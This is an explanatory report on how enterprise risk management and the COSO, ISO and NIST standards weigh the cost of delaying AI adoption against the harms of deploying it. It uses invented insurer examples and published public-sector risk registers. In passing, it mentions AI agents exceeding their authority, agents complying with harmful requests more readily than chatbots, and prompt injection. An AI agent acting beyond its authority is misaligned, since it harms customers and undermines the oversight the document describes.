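# How company risk management weighs the risk of not adopting AI against the harms of deploying it

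## How companies manage risk, and the two ways an AI decision can go wrong

A company deciding whether to use artificial intelligence (AI) faces risks either way. If it deploys a system, the system may harm the company, its customers or people who have never dealt with the company. If it holds back, it may lose business to competitors that went ahead. Large organisations weigh such risks through enterprise risk management (ERM), the process by which a whole organisation identifies, assesses, responds to and reports the risks to its objectives. Some observers believe ERM lets companies deploy AI too soon, while others believe it keeps them waiting too long.

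The word "enterprise" in enterprise risk management (ERM) means that a company considers its risks together, so that senior leaders can compare them and decide where to spend money and attention. This differs from the habit of leaving fire to the safety officer, fraud to the accountants and exchange rates to the treasurer.

### How a risk reaches the board

An insurer might want an AI system to assess claims for storm damage. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the usual risk management cycle in six steps: establish the context, identify the risks, analyse them, rank them, respond, and keep watching. The guide deals with computer security, but it adapts the cycle from general models, and the cycle fits the insurer well enough.

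The context is what the insurer wants to achieve and what its regulators and customers expect of it. Identification begins when someone in the claims department writes down a possible event, such as the system rejecting valid claims because it misreads photographs of old roofs. A colleague then estimates how likely the event is and how much harm it would do, and combines the two estimates into a score that determines the risk's rank.

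The insurer then chooses how to respond to the risk. *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Calagna, Cassidy and Park, 2021) applies five possible responses to AI models. It was written for COSO, a private body with one of the best-known ERM frameworks. The insurer could accept the wrong rejections as tolerable. It could avoid them by dropping the system or confining it to simple claims, or reduce them by having an employee check every rejection. It could share the risk, for instance by paying a specialist firm to monitor the system. The fifth response, "pursue", means taking on more risk for better performance, as the insurer would if it extended the system to fire and flood claims.

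An organisation records each risk in a risk register, along with its score, owner and planned response. The owner is accountable for keeping the risk within the organisation's requirements. One of NIST's sample entries is a ransomware attack that cuts off the financial systems. It has top priority, a high score, two countermeasures (splitting up the internal network and improving the backups), a cost of $3.7 million and a named owner with a deputy. Another is a computer stolen from the reception area, where the response is to accept the risk and spend nothing.

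Inherent risk is the size of a risk before controls are applied, and residual risk is its size afterward. Without any check, the insurer's system might wrongly reject one valid claim in 20. If an employee reviews each rejection, that might fall to one in 200, but only if the review is careful. If the employee has 400 files to clear in a day and clicks "agree" on nearly all of them, the residual risk stays close to the inherent risk, even if the risk register lists a lower figure. The estimate of inherent risk is often a guess as well because, as NIST remarks, an enterprise has usually taken some precautions before anyone measures the risk.

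Whether one in 200 is good enough depends on the insurer's risk appetite, which is the kind and amount of risk an organisation says it will accept to pursue its objectives. Appetite statements tend to be broad, so managers translate them into narrower limits, called tolerances. In an example from NIST, the appetite is that an email service should work for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is that no interruption in core hours may last more than five minutes.

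Senior leaders set the company's risk appetite, and departments send their risk registers up to them. Risk officers merge the registers, put the entries on a common scale and pass on those that look important at the next level. An executive risk committee may see a list of ten risks. The board sees the most serious, and leaders may continue, accelerate, reduce, delay or cancel a project in response. On paper, then, the process can speed up a project as well as stop it. But a risk that no department recorded will not reach the board this way, and one that matters a great deal to the claims department may be dropped when the registers are merged.

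### Who owns the risk and who checks

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, sorts the people involved into three "lines". The first line is the business unit that provides the product. It owns the risk, which in the insurer's case falls to the head of claims. The second line is the risk function, made up of specialists in risk, compliance or information security who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the arrangement works and reports to the board. The board sets the risk appetite and oversees all three lines. The IIA's *Statements of Position* have included a revised version of this model since 8 July 2026, but its core structure is unchanged, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

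Under this division of labour, the manager who wants an AI system, and whose targets it would help to meet, also owns the risk that it goes wrong. The specialists who challenge that manager are part of management too. In the earlier version of the model, the IIA accepted that they are "never fully independent from management", even where they have a direct line to the board, as the law requires in some organisations, mainly regulated financial institutions. Internal auditors stay independent by not taking management's decisions, so they can criticise a launch but cannot forbid it.

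### Too early and too late

In *Risk Leaders, Don't Let FOMO Force a Hasty Move on AI*, Alms (2025) describes two possible errors: a company that waits too long to adopt AI may fall behind, and one that moves too fast may deploy unproven technology.

Suppose the insurer switches the system on in spring, before anyone has tested it on old roofs. After the autumn storms, the system rejects 2,000 valid claims. This is a deployment harm, meaning damage caused by an AI system in use. Some policyholders appeal, and the insurer has to pay their claims, its legal fees and perhaps a fine. Others give up and repair their roofs with their own savings. Their loss is an external harm, meaning one that falls on people other than the deployer. The insurer is never charged for it, and the unpaid claims look like a saving in its accounts.

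Now suppose the system is reliable, but the insurer keeps its old procedure for three more years while rivals settle claims in a day and charge lower premiums. Customers leave, and the insurer's shareholders and staff are the first to lose. This is inaction risk, the loss a firm may suffer because it adopts AI late or not at all. Customers who stay also lose, since they wait weeks for money they could have had at once. But the rivals' shareholders gain much of what the insurer's shareholders lose, so a large private loss from delay may be a small loss to society. Conversely, a hospital that is slow to adopt a good diagnostic tool may lose little money while its patients lose a great deal.

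Deploying AI now is premature if waiting or running a pilot has a higher expected value. A pilot is a limited trial meant to teach the firm something before it commits. Because the losses fall on different people, deployment can be premature in two senses. It is privately premature if waiting or piloting is better when counting only the firm's own gains and losses, and socially premature if waiting or piloting is better when counting everyone's.

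In symbols, let V(now) be what the firm expects to gain by deploying today, and V(wait) what it expects to gain by waiting or piloting and then choosing as well as it can. V(wait) includes the option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more. Let C(now) and C(wait) be the expected net cost to everybody else: external harm, plus any profit the firm merely takes from rivals, less the benefits that outsiders enjoy. Deploying now is privately premature when

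V(wait) > V(now)

and socially premature when

V(wait) − C(wait) > V(now) − C(now).

Some invented figures for the insurer, in millions of dollars, show how the two can come apart.

| | Value to the insurer | Net cost to others | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Pilot first | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Deploying now rather than later earns the insurer an extra million but costs other people an extra 2.5 million, so it is the right decision for the insurer and the wrong one for society. Better ordinary risk management would not change that decision, because the insurer has not misjudged its own interests. A rule that made the insurer pay for all of the harm would change it. The hospital is in the opposite position, because deploying now is premature for the hospital itself, but society would be better off with the tool in use.

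NIST describes ERM as a way to protect the enterprise's own mission, finances and reputation. Under this approach, harm to outsiders counts when it could lead to a lawsuit, a fine or a scandal for the company. A board can choose to weigh other harms to outsiders too, and the IIA includes customers and the public among the stakeholders whose interests an organisation should consider.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

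The insurer's system might recommend a decision to an employee, or it might decide the claim and pay it. Calagna and colleagues made this distinction in 2021, when they rated a model that suggests the next song as less risky than one that automates insurance underwriting. AI agents take the second kind of use further, since they are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and act in other systems with little human input. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance for companies that use agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Computer Weekly's report on the January launch mentioned agents that update customer databases or process payments.

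When a tool only advises, its mistake has no effect until a person acts on it, and that person may notice the mistake first. When an agent makes the same mistake, it has already sent the payment or changed the customer's record, and other systems then use the changed record. An agent can also repeat the error across thousands of files before anyone checks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expect agents to compound AI's reliability problems because, according to a summary by the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. The difference between tools and agents is one of degree, since a tired employee who approves every recommendation adds little protection.

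Tests of the underlying model may not carry over to agents built on it either. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language models working as chatbots. A company that has safely used a model to draft letters for a year therefore has only part of the information it needs before letting that model act as an agent.

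Both errors are more serious with AI agents than with AI that only gives advice. Agents save more labour, so a company loses more by delaying, and their mistakes are harder to undo, so a pilot is more valuable. The most obvious control is to have a person approve each step, but this removes part of the saving that made the agent attractive. Approval, and what happens when controls lag behind, therefore matter more for agents than for earlier software.

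### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that corporate risk processes push firms toward early deployment. A project's sponsor owns its risk, the people who challenge the project answer to the same management, and harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it also affects the firm. A risk register full of controls may also make a launch seem well managed when nobody has tested whether the controls work. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore told the panel behind MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* that in companies "the fear of missing out often dominates". The professional association ISACA complained in *When Corporate Wisdom Meets Artificial Intelligence* that firms were racing to use AI tools while many risk management efforts fell behind.

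The rival hypothesis is that the same processes make firms too cautious. A risk register lists what could go wrong with a project, but it may not list what the firm would lose by not having the project or make anyone responsible for that loss, even though NIST includes failing to pursue an opportunity among the risks to identify. Each specialist who reviews a proposal can expect blame for a disaster and little credit for a success. The consultancy EY, which has an interest in the matter, argues that firms often leave the risk of inaction unmanaged and that they cite "caution" to justify the status quo. According to the business school IMD, a company that judges AI projects one at a time can stifle innovation that it would have supported had it looked at them as a portfolio. Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model* describes a default attitude in which companies are satisfied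 once they have reduced legal and compliance risks to a safe minimum.

Some of this testimony is less direct evidence than it seems. Chesterman spoke of what companies want, but a firm may rush into AI even if its risk process discourages it. On the same panel, Sanjay Sarma of MIT said that the range of risks was causing "analysis paralysis", but his complaint was that companies had failed to map the risks, and a company that hasn't done so could just as well go ahead as delay. Both hypotheses could also be true if firms approve cheap office tools with little scrutiny but stall on systems at the core of the business. Or the risk process may make no difference, because the chief executive decided beforehand and the paperwork was done afterwards.

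### What evidence would tell them apart

Whether a firm adopted AI too early depends on what it could reasonably expect when it decided. Some firms are right to move early, and a sound decision can still end badly, so neither speed nor a bad outcome is enough to show that a decision was premature.

The most informative cases would be the projects that a committee only just approved or only just refused. The committee is too lenient if the barely approved projects tend to lose money for reasons a pilot would have revealed, and too strict if the barely refused ones tend to pay off when a similar firm tries them. An average over all projects would not show this, because one great success can offset the losses from a dozen premature launches.

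A change in a company's approval process would also help show whether it launches AI too early or too late. When a company introduces an approval gate, a point at which a named person or committee must agree before an AI project goes further, launches will probably come later. If the company's losses then fall by more than the profit it gives up, the gate has corrected a tendency to launch too early. If it gives up more than it saves, the gate has created a tendency to launch too late. Comparing firms with and without gates gives weaker evidence, because those with gates may be larger or more closely regulated, and slower for those reasons.

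Risk registers and minutes could show what information decision-makers had, but only if read alongside the other papers they received. A register with 40 harms and no entry for delay seems likely to encourage caution, but the board may have seen the case for speed in a strategy paper or budget that never went through the risk function.

An AI system that injures people may lead to a lawsuit or news coverage, while the profit a company missed by not adopting AI leaves hardly any trace. A count of public incidents will therefore favour the hypothesis that companies deploy AI too early. Firms that sell AI services have reason to publicise the hypothesis that companies adopt it too late. An investigator can tell from a company's profits only whether a deployment was premature for the company, not whether it was premature for society. If an insurer used AI to decide claims, for example, the investigator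 would also have to find the policyholders who never appealed a denial and ask what they paid for repairs.

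## Whether risk standards count inaction as a risk

Companies can base their ERM on published standards. The two best-known general ones come from COSO, the private body whose 2021 paper on AI is mentioned above, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Neither is mandatory. Both define risk broadly enough to include what a company loses by waiting to adopt AI. It is less clear who should compare that loss with the harm an AI system may do, or how.

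### Missed gains in the general standards

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be positive, negative or both. An event can also be something expected that does not happen. Suppose the insurer from the previous section expects 90% of its customers to renew, but only 80% do because a rival settles claims faster. Under ISO's definitions, the missing renewals are an event and the chance of losing them is a risk, as is the chance of wrongly rejecting a claim.

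The idea predates the current wave of AI. The previous edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2009), had the same definition and listed taking more risk "in order to pursue an opportunity" among the possible responses. FM magazine's *COSO shows how to put risk assessment into practice* (2012) reports that Patchin Curtis of Deloitte, who co-wrote COSO's paper on risk assessment, wanted companies to manage risk without "forgoing desirable opportunities". eCampusOntario's open textbook *COSO Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Framework* explains that risk in COSO's current framework (2017) is the possibility that events will affect an organisation's strategy and business objectives, and that the effect may be positive or negative.

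Both definitions depend on a company's objectives, so the same definition can lead a company to adopt AI slowly or hastily. If the insurer's only written objective for its claims department is to pay every valid claim correctly, slow adoption doesn't count as a risk. If the objective is to keep its market share, delay becomes a risk. If the objective is to have AI agents handling claims by December, any delay is a risk by definition, even if waiting would have been worthwhile.

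Under ISO's process, a company considers the gain from acting at several steps. When setting criteria for judging risks, it should decide how to measure consequences, "both positive and negative". When identifying risks, it should look for opportunities as well as threats. When choosing a response, it should weigh the benefits for its objectives against the costs, effort and disadvantages. Because one possible response is not to start the activity, the insurer can weigh the launch itself this way, as well as a choice between two safety checks.

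ISO also warns that a response can introduce new risks, which the company must then manage. Shelving the AI system is a response that removes the risk of wrongful rejections by software but may create a risk of losing customers. On a strict reading, the company should put that new risk through the same cycle as any other. But somebody has to notice it first, and ISO gives no example of a risk that a company creates by not acting.

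COSO's guidance applies to delay in a different way, through the choice of strategy. *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) criticises organisations for often considering risk only as a threat to a strategy they have already chosen. COSO wants them to examine what each option would commit them to before they choose, because "Each alternative strategy has its own risk profile". Keeping human assessors for another three years is one such alternative, and its profile might include fewer strange errors, slower payments and more departing customers. COSO's executive summary does not list doing nothing separately, but a board that compared only different ways of adopting AI would not have properly evaluated the alternatives.

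COSO similarly describes risk appetite as guidance on what an organisation should pursue as well as what it should not, and as a range of appropriate practices more than a fixed limit. A limit can only stop a project, but an insurer could also use a risk appetite statement of this kind to tell its claims department that it wants small payments automated and will tolerate occasional overpayment, but will accept no unreviewed refusals.

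Both COSO and ISO assign this comparison to the top of the company. COSO expects management to examine alternative strategies, and the board to review and challenge the chosen strategy, the risk appetite and large decisions such as how to allocate capital. ISO makes top management accountable for managing risk and the oversight body, usually the board, accountable for overseeing it. Neither requires a specific person to estimate the loss from delay. An insurer's head of claims may therefore be responsible for the risk of wrongful rejections while nobody is responsible for the risk of losing renewals through delay.

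COSO and ISO have not yet replaced either text. COSO still presents the 2017 framework as its updated edition. ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 31000, which has reached the committee draft stage. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, gives 1 March 2026 as the closing date for comments.

### What the AI standards add

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applies ISO 31000 to AI and keeps its broad definition of risk and the option of pursuing an opportunity. Much of what it adds concerns ways AI can go wrong, such as models that nobody can explain or technology that is not yet mature. A risk officer who works through these sources of risk will find many reminders of the harm of deploying AI but few of the harm of delaying it.

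ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. A company can obtain a certificate for meeting these requirements. To meet them, it must address opportunities as well as risks and assess how its AI could affect individuals and societies. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on that assessment, which covers benefits as well as harms.

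These impact assessments can cover two things that ordinary ERM tends to miss: harm to outsiders and the benefits outsiders forgo when a company delays. The insurer's lost market share doesn't fit naturally in them, because that loss falls on the company itself. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company runs the required processes, not that it launched its AI at the right time.

NIST comes closest to calling for an explicit decision on whether to proceed. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide separate from the ERM guide described earlier, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", a company documents a system's potential benefits and the potential costs of its errors, including non-financial costs. It should then know enough to make an initial decision. Under "manage", it determines whether the system achieves its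 purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed, and it considers workable alternatives that do not use AI. NIST makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk.

Where a system's risks are unacceptable, for example because it is already causing severe harm, NIST advises the organisation to stop developing and deploying it until it can manage the risks. NIST describes no equivalent point at which delay becomes unacceptable and the organisation ought to move. There is a fair case for this difference, since some severe harms are irreversible and a company that waits can usually still adopt later, even if on worse terms. The framework doesn't make every user cautious, however, because NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. A company that tolerates a lot, or estimates a system's benefits generously when documenting them, will seldom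 reach the point of stopping.

### Two COSO papers on AI

COSO has published two papers on AI that give different impressions of inaction. In the 2021 paper, Calagna and colleagues treat delay as a danger. They report that 56% of surveyed AI adopters were slowing adoption because of emerging risks, and warn that this "may not be feasible for long" if organisations are to stay competitive. They suggest that better risk management may be more prudent than "tapping the brakes".

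The figure comes from a 2020 survey by Deloitte, the consultancy where all three authors worked. In the same survey, 71% of the adopters expected to increase their investment in AI in the next fiscal year. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least 27% were slowing adoption while planning to spend more. Slowing down may have meant testing more carefully or launching fewer systems at a time.

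The adopters also had reason to be careful. For each of 11 kinds of risk, from security flaws to angry customers, between 52% and 62% reported major or extreme concern, and no more than 40% felt fully prepared. Only about a third kept a formal inventory of the AI they were using. For a company in that position, a slower rollout could be part of good risk management, and Calagna and colleagues write that organisations should not implement AI without addressing its trustworthiness. Their advice to manage the risks instead of slowing down assumes that companies can put controls in place quickly enough. Their warning about competitiveness is reasonable, but it is conjecture, because they do not estimate what a slower company would lose, and their firm sells help with adoption.

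The later paper, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett et al., February 2026), covers AI that produces text, images or code, including agents built on it. It starts by advising companies to determine whether generative AI is the right tool before they assess the risks of a proposed use, because simpler software may be more reliable. The insurer might find that a program with fixed rules can pay small claims for broken windows, and that it needs generative AI only to read surveyors' reports.

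Emett and co-authors list only risks that come from using AI, including confident falsehoods, bias, dependence on vendors and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a system reads. They call AI's rapid arrival in companies "welcome", but their risk assessment leaves out the harm of adopting it late, such as losing customers to a faster rival.

COSO's 2021 and 2026 papers may differ because they use different frameworks, not because COSO changed its mind. Calagna and colleagues based the 2021 paper on COSO's enterprise risk management (ERM) framework, which covers the choice of strategy. The 2026 paper builds on COSO's 2013 internal control framework, which helps an organisation reach the objectives it already has. Someone who checks whether an automated payment matches an invoice does not need to know what competitors are doing. But a company that uses the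 2026 paper as its only guide to adoption will have a long list of harms from deploying AI and no risks of not adopting it to weigh against them.

Pressure to adopt appears in the 2026 paper under accountability rather than risk. Emett et al. want companies to tie performance objectives to the results of generative AI where relevant, and they list adoption rates among the possible measures, along with accuracy, safety and compliance. An adoption rate measures how many people use a tool, not whether the company would have lost by waiting. A manager with a target to meet, especially one that affects pay, has a reason to launch even where a pilot would be more valuable. A company could thus leave the losses from delay out of its risk assessment while setting targets that ignore the benefits of waiting.

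According to the same paper, generative AI is so easy to obtain that employees may start using it outside formal channels ("shadow AI"). If the insurer's board puts off a decision for a year, its assessors may still paste claimants' letters into a public chatbot. The insurer would then bear some of the harm of deployment without the controls of a planned deployment, and probably with little of its benefit.

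### COSO's attempt to make ERM affect decisions

In May 2026 COSO published a third paper, about ERM in general. In *From Guidance to Action*, Luttenton, Samp and Stone (2026) argue that many companies produce risk registers and coloured charts that don't affect their decisions. They drew on interviews and on a survey of risk leaders and practitioners that COSO ran with the consultancy Crowe, where all three work. Almost all respondents (98%) thought ERM should play a more strategic role. Asked how people most commonly saw their programme, 54% chose a compliance or assurance function and 28% a strategic partner. Only 7% of programmes were fully integrated into strategy decisions.

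The paper gives no sample size, and people who work in risk management are likely to want it to have more influence. The 7% figure is better evidence, because the respondents had little reason to understate their own importance. However, "fully integrated" is a demanding standard. *Few companies strategically using risk management*, in Journal of Accountancy, reports a separate survey of 273 senior finance leaders in which nearly half said their organisations consider existing risk exposures when evaluating new strategic initiatives.

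Luttenton and colleagues explicitly count missed gains as part of risk, writing that it includes "value left on the table" when nobody considers the upside. They also object to scoring risk by multiplying likelihood by impact (discussed in the next section), because a single number hides the range of possible outcomes. They recommend instead a few scenarios, a statement of what the company gains and gives up, and triggers, meaning signals agreed in advance that will make leaders reconsider. One of their questions for a major initiative is which outcomes would make it unacceptable "or leave meaningful upside uncaptured".

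Their worked examples mostly concern projects already under way. A bank that expands into riskier lending tightens its terms if early repayment problems exceed an agreed range. A leadership team reconsiders an investment if costs overrun or too few people adopt the new system. These triggers protect a company from carrying on too long. A company that has decided to wait could set similar triggers for reconsidering that choice. The insurer might agree to reopen its decision if renewals fall by three percentage points, or if the error rate in a competitor's published trial drops below its own staff's. Without such a trigger, a decision to wait can last for years because nobody has set a date to review it.

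The paper also quotes five survey answers about how ERM influenced a decision or outcome. Three describe withdrawing or slowing down: an energy firm left a product line, a financial firm was advised to stop dealing with a broker who faced bribery charges, and a transport firm took a more measured approach to a project. The other two describe a plan for fixing technology problems and a workshop that fed into a strategic plan. None describes ERM persuading a company to move faster. Five hand-picked answers cannot establish a tendency, and one interviewee is a counterexample, a chief risk officer at a brokerage firm who described the risk team's job as finding "a pathway to yes". Still, the answers are consistent with the suspicion that companies more readily credit risk management with avoiding a loss than with taking an opportunity.

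### Is there a method for the comparison?

Critics could argue that the standards count inaction as a risk but give companies no method for comparing it with the harms of deploying AI. The first claim is largely right for the general standards, whose definition of risk covers missed gains. It is weaker for the AI standards, which deal more with the benefits of a system than with a company's losses from going without it.

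Those are different quantities, and confusing them can mislead a company in either direction. Suppose the insurer's AI system would save $2 million a year for three years but has a fault that would cost $1.5 million if it launched today. A six-month pilot with negligible cost would reveal the fault in time to fix it.

| Option | Savings ($ million) | Cost of the fault ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
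|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Pilot for six months, then launch | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pilot is a better choice than launching now, but an assessor who weighs benefits of $6 million against costs of $1.5 million will recommend launching now, because that is better than never launching. The assessor has counted three years of savings as the benefit of launching now, when it brings forward only six months of them.

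In a variant of the example, no pilot can fix the fault, which would cost $7 million. Launching would then lose the insurer $1 million, so the assessor recommends against it. But if rivals are adopting similar systems, and the insurer would lose $3 million in profit from departing customers unless it kept up, not launching is worse for the insurer than launching. The assessor wrongly assumed that a company that does nothing will stay as it is.

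The critics' other point, that there is no method, needs qualifying. A Society of Actuaries newsletter (2019) does describe COSO's framework as "by no means prescriptive" and short of concrete suggestions, which it calls both a strength and a weakness. Calagna and colleagues pose, as a question to ponder, whether a company factors risks and rewards into its decisions to go ahead or stop, but they give no procedure for doing so. ISO calls for balancing benefits and costs but gives no common unit for them and no weight for harm to outsiders.

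However, the only entry in ISO 31000's bibliography is IEC 31010, a standard on risk assessment techniques. These include cost-benefit analysis and decision trees, which are diagrams of each choice, its possible results and their probabilities. Either technique would have worked for the insurer's three options. But the standards don't require companies to assess waiting, piloting and launching in the same analysis, or to make someone responsible for supplying the figures for waiting. Such a requirement alone would not settle much, because a sponsor could invent a large loss from delay as easily as a risk officer could invent a large harm.

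### Whether the comparison belongs to strategy

A defender of the standards can reply that they were never meant for this comparison. COSO's framework, in a passage that Luttenton and colleagues quote, states that ERM "does not create the entity's strategy, but it influences its development". Risk officers supply information to the people who set strategy, who can already account for lost customers in their business plans, market forecasts and budgets. A standard meant for banks, hospitals and bus companies also could not contain a formula for what each would lose by delaying.

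Keeping the roles separate also has an advantage. A risk officer who had to answer for lost sales as well as accidents might challenge the head of claims less firmly. The board may learn more from one adviser who argues for speed and another who looks for faults than from two who have each privately settled on a compromise.

This reply is persuasive about where the decision belongs, but it works in practice only if information about risk arrives before the decision, and COSO's own survey suggests that it often does not. Luttenton and colleagues describe companies in which risk updates appear after leaders have set priorities and allocated money, so ERM can only document the choice. Such a company is more likely to deploy early, because the board hears the case for speed first and sees the risk register only after the launch date is fixed.

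Many uses of AI never reach a strategy meeting. A claims manager who wants a tool for summarising surveyors' reports will probably apply to a review committee, whose forms cover privacy, bias and security. The committee may reasonably consider competition a matter for strategists, who have never heard of the tool. This division of labour favours delay, because the forms cover possible harms but not the time 200 assessors lose without the tool. The same standards can therefore push a company towards haste in its largest AI projects and excessive caution in its small ones.

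Strategy-setting also does little for people outside the company, because a business plan usually leaves out harm to them. Impact assessments under ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 could cover that harm, if the board reads them with the business plan before it decides.

### The texts side by side

| Text | Where the gain from acting enters | Where harm enters | Who compares them | How it covers the loss from waiting |
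|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSO, ERM framework (2017) | Value created; alternative strategies | Effects on strategy and objectives | Management, challenged by the board | Only if waiting is one of the alternatives |
| ISO 31000 (2018) | Positive effects; taking risk for an opportunity | Negative effects; consequences for stakeholders | Top management, overseen by the board | Implied by the definition of risk |
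| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | As in ISO 31000 | As in ISO 31000, with risk sources specific to AI | As in ISO 31000 | Implied, with few reminders |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Opportunities the company must address | Consequences for the company, individuals and societies | The company's management | No separate item |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Benefits to individuals and societies | Harms to individuals and societies | Whoever the company assigns | Only as benefits that outsiders would miss |
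| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Documented benefits | Documented costs, including non-financial ones | Executive leadership | No separate item; a point for stopping but none for moving |
| Calagna and colleagues (2021) | Competitiveness; rewards of each use | Bias, misuse of data, attacks, opaque results | Management; the board for risks beyond appetite | A warning without an estimate |
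| Emett and co-authors (February 2026) | Objectives of each use; adoption rates as a possible measure | Falsehoods, bias, prompt injection, vendor dependence | A committee drawn from several departments | Not among the listed risks |
| Luttenton and colleagues (May 2026) | Upside in scenarios | Downside in scenarios; unacceptable outcomes | Leaders who approve and fund the project | A question about uncaptured upside |

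## How a risk register scores harm and delay

Many organisations fill in a risk register by giving each risk two marks from one to five, one for how likely it is and one for how much damage it would do. They multiply the two to get a score between 1 and 25. The UK government recommends this method to public bodies in its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), with these bands for likelihood and financial loss:

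| Mark | Likelihood | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–50,000 |
| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–200,000 |
| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–1 million |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million |

A 30% chance of losing £100,000 therefore scores 3 × 3 = 9. When nobody can put a figure on the damage, as with lost public trust, the government advises teams to agree an impact score with experts. A risk matrix is a grid of 25 squares, with likelihood along one side and impact along the other.

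A committee can use a matrix to compare a lawsuit and a power failure on one page. It is harder to compare the harm an AI system may do with the loss from not having it, because the harm usually comes from one project, while the loss from falling behind affects the whole company.

### An invented example

Suppose the insurer from the earlier sections is considering an AI agent that would decide and pay claims. The figures here are invented. The risk officer uses the likelihood bands above but sets the impact bands higher to suit a large company, scoring a loss of $1–5 million as 3, $5–50 million as 4 and anything more as 5.

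| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent denies valid claims | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The agent leaks customers' data | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| The agent exceeds its authority | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| The insurer falls behind on AI | 4 | 5 | 20 |

Falling behind scores more than twice as high as any of the harms, and the register's planned response to it is to deploy the claims agent. An executive who reads this register will probably conclude that the project reduces the insurer's largest risk while adding three smaller ones.

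The officer's estimates in money, all for a single year, lead to a different conclusion.

| Risk | Probability | Loss if it happens ($ million) | Expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims denied | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Data leaked | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Authority exceeded | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| All three harms | | | 2.4 |
| Falling behind on AI | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |

At first the case for the agent looks even stronger, with $60 million against $2.4 million. But the agent will not prevent the whole $60 million loss. Rivals may also be using AI to set prices, detect fraud and sell policies, and a claims agent does nothing about those. Suppose it removes 2% of the expected loss. The benefit to credit to the project is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it:

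$60 million − $58.8 million = $1.2 million.

That is half the expected cost of the harms, so the ranking reverses. The insurer might still be right to deploy the agent if it saves enough in wages, but the fear of falling behind does not justify the project by itself.

The mistake grows when several departments use the same entry. If they credited each of 20 projects with preventing the same $60 million loss, their estimates would add up to $1.2 billion in prevented losses.

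### A register with no entry for delay

If the risk officer deletes the last row, launching the agent adds $2.4 million of expected harm to the register, and not launching it adds nothing. Better controls may shrink the harm but will rarely bring it to zero, so delay will almost always score better, however useful the agent is. If the agent would prevent 10% of the loss from falling behind, or $6 million, launching would be well worth the harm, but the register would not show this.

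The UK government's toolkit comes close to this design. Its nine categories of risk, which include security, fairness and legal compliance, cover what may go wrong with an AI system an organisation uses. The government warns that fear of unknown risks can be a barrier to adoption, and it lists "innovation stagnation" among the possible impacts. But the toolkit has no question about what happens if the department keeps its old process.

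Surveys of risk can have the same gap. *The 3 Categories of AI Risk*, from NC State's ERM Initiative, draws on a global survey of executives carried out with the consultancy Protiviti. Its categories are data and cybersecurity, integration with existing systems, and staff skills. All three are obstacles to using AI well, and low adoption appears only as a result of poor integration. None of them covers what a company loses by deciding not to use AI.

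### AI in published registers

Some public bodies list slow AI adoption as a risk. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, used to record "AI Utilisation" as an opportunity. According to its *Key risks to achieving our objectives*, the ICO changed this in 2025/26 to a threat, "Insufficient AI Adoption and Utilisation", which it rates as medium. It said the new wording better reflected current risks.

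The ICO rated another risk, "AI Regulation", as high throughout the year. This risk concerns the ICO's ability to regulate other organisations as AI spreads, not the damage that its own AI tools might do, so the two ratings are not a comparison of harm with delay.

Brent Council, a local authority in London, scores only the harms of using AI. The entry added to its *AI Strategic Risk Register* in January 2026 covers unauthorised use of generative AI, dependence on outside platforms, cyber attacks and weak control of information. The council rates it 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood, for a score of 12, and aims to reduce that to 6. It mentions AI's benefits outside the scores, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Update* (2026), an audit committee agenda item that describes an expanding use of AI to improve efficiency and modernise services.

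| Organisation | Rating for AI harms | Rating for slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| ICO, 2025/26 | None among the risks it describes | Medium |
| Brent Council, January 2026 | 12 out of 25, target 6 | None in the AI entry |

Brent's risk register is biased towards delay, but it has not kept the council's adoption of AI slow. Internal auditors gave the council's AI governance only "limited assurance" in October 2025, and the council now describes the core risk as adoption outpacing its ability to govern AI. Departments had taken up AI before the council had a strategy for it and before the risk reached the strategic register, so the register could not have delayed those early uses. The council's planned actions, such as staff training and stricter checks on suppliers, are meant to make adoption safer, and none of them is a general halt.

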